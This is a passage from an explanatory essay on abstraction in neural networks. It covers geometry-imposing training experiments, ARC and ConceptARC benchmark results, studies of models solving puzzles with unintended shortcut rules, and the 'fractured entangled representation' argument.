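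The other experiment trained the geometry directly and left out the prediction of responses. Each trial belongs to one of eight conditions, given by its context, correct response and outcome. To get the directions for context, the program subtracts the average activations in one context from those in the other, holding response and outcome fixed. This gives four directions, one for each combination of response and outcome. It does the same for response and for outcome, and training minimises

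L = Σᵥ Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(dᵥᵢ, dᵥⱼ)],

where v is one of the three variables and dᵥᵢ is its ith direction. The loss is zero when all four directions for each variable are parallel, which is an abstraction score of 1.

Sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, a 2.7-fold increase. Accuracy on the second word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%. The effect depended on which layers the researchers trained:

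| Layers with imposed geometry | Gain in accuracy on the second word (points) |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 4.8 (not significant) |
| Middle third | 16.6 |
| Upper third | 20.6 |
| All | 17.8 |

This is the most direct evidence that abstraction can improve a language model's performance. The loss does not specify which word to output, and the gains come from the layers where abstract codes for context normally form.

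But the training gives the model information about the correct answer. To sort trials into the eight conditions, the program uses the true context and the correct response, neither of which the model receives before it answers. Making the directions parallel also pushes the model to represent these variables clearly, for example by separating trials where left is correct from trials where right is correct. The missing control is a model trained with the same labels to make context and response easy to decode but not parallel. If that model improved just as much, the improvement would come from the information rather than the geometry.

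The two experiments also suggest that the abstraction score isn't what limits performance. Imposing the geometry on the upper layers raised their score to about 0.87, but accuracy on the second word reached only about 66%. Fine-tuning on the task reached 77% accuracy with a score of 0.64. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different layers, but learning the task clearly helped the models in a way that parallel directions alone did not.

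### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The reversal task has one hidden variable with two values. A broader test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, containment and small numbers.

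ConceptARC is a simpler relative that groups its puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Here is a puzzle modelled on one from ConceptARC:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 5 8 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 4 4 6 9 9 | 6 |
| Example 3 | 1 1 3 1 1 | 3 |
| Test | 8 3 5 | ? |

The output in every example is the colour in the middle, so the answer is 3. It can't be the rarest colour, because all three colours in the first example appear once, and it can't depend on the length of the row, which varies.

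The best models have almost exhausted these puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark, ARC Prize, listed these scores in November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the foundation's yearly competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it rose to 91.25% in 2026.

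These scores measure whole systems, though, and the network is only one part of each. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard software used to compare companies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for an earlier model with the standard software, while the foundation's main table lists 99.95% for that generation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 when the software kept its past reasoning and compressed the record as it grew long. The weights were the same in each case, so differences in the network's representations before the game began can't explain the gap.

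Many systems also write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test candidate programs for a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises the results. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many such design choices. A system like this can find a general rule by trial and error even if its network's first guess was poor.

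### The intended rule or a shortcut?

A correct answer to a grid puzzle doesn't show which rule the solver used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models from that year 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked them to state their rule along with each answer. People then judged whether the rule captured the intended idea, fit the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

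On the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an unintended rule. The rule takes the numbers that appear least often and returns the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This fits all three examples in the table above. On the test row it gives 5, because all three numbers appear once and 5 is the second smallest. In the original puzzle, the same rule happened to produce the right answer. The rule relies on numerical order, but the numbers are only arbitrary names for colours.

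With text input, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than people (73.0%). But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 19% for Claude. In their rules, the models mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people did, and objects and shapes less often.

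A model could state one rule and use another, but the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids were impossible to classify. If all of these rules hid shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not exploit the numbers.

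Given images and Python tools, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often recognised the rule but failed to draw the result, partly because it misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy on images can therefore understate a model's grasp of a concept, although accuracy in another format can overstate it.

Beger and colleagues didn't test the models of late 2026, which may use fewer shortcuts. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI systems' reasoning still depended on how well their training covered a subject. High scores on later puzzles can't show whether this has changed, since a system that knows the format well enough can solve new puzzles in it without a more general ability.

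### Ten tests of the same rule

Testing one rule on many new grids is a good way to expose a shortcut, which should fail on some of them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles and made 1,600, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the grids correctly. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

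If the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. It solved all ten for 23%, which suggests that it had the right rule for a fair number of puzzles. For many others, it probably had a partial rule, or had the right rule but sometimes misapplied it. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, so unsolvable grids are not the main reason the model often failed to solve all ten.

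Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen represents a puzzle after reading the three examples. They labelled each puzzle by its layout (what is on the grid), its action (such as recolouring or moving objects) and its concept. For each kind of label, they compared a puzzle with one that shared its label and one that didn't, and calculated how often its representation was closer to that of the puzzle with the same label. This would happen 50% of the time by chance.

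In the early layers, layout mattered most. The figure for action rose from 61.6% at the start to 73.4% at layer 39, where the figures for concept and layout were 64.5% and 62.5%. Comparing only puzzles with similar-looking grids lowered the peak for action by only 1.8 points. The model thus shifts from grouping puzzles by how they look to grouping them by what the solver has to do, although it groups them less by the broader concepts that inspired the benchmark.

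How cleanly a network groups puzzles by action isn't simply related to its capability. VARC, a small network that learned only from the examples in these 1,600 puzzles, grouped them by action far more cleanly than Qwen did (86.2%). Yet it answered only 17.6% of the test grids correctly, and it solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles. VARC's codes are learned labels, one per puzzle, so they aren't strictly comparable with Qwen's activations, but they show that a network can sort puzzles by the required action without being able to carry it out.

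When the researchers gave VARC 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and all ten grids for 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. Having too few examples had evidently caused much of its poor performance. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about representations is correlational, and suggest testing for a causal link by shifting a puzzle's representation towards another action and checking whether the output changes to match.

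### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) challenges the assumption that better performance implies better representations. It compares small networks that each produce a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole image. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel also produces an image, which shows what that unit contributes.

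Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the program bred new variants from them. Others had the same layout but were trained with ordinary gradient descent to copy the finished images. The two kinds of network produce nearly identical pictures, but their internal representations are very different. In the bred network for a skull, the hidden units show recognisable, symmetrical pieces of the design, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained copy, the units show irregular patches, and changing a weight tends to distort the whole picture.

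Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should vary independently, such as the mouth and the eyes, change together. They propose that large models may have the same flaw, which could harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning, even when test scores are excellent.

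The comparison shows that these networks can be organised differently and still produce identical output. The wider proposal is much less secure, because copying one image is an unusual task, with no new cases where a reusable code would help. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, networks trained on one or two tasks also failed to form abstract codes, but the same kind of training produced them when there were many related tasks. Gradient training alone is therefore not enough to cause the flaw.

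The bred networks also had an advantage because visitors kept choosing, over many generations, images whose variants looked interesting. This favours networks in which a small change produces a sensible new picture. A network trained to copy the final image isn't selected for this property. The difference between the two may come more from the sequence of goals than from the method of adjusting weights.

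Evidence from large models is mixed. Almost all the neurons in Cammarata's retrained image networks were easy to interpret, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards disorder. Qwen's uneven results on ten tests of one rule could come from a fractured representation, but also from simple slips or partial rules. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how well models with equal scores but different internal organisation learn something new.
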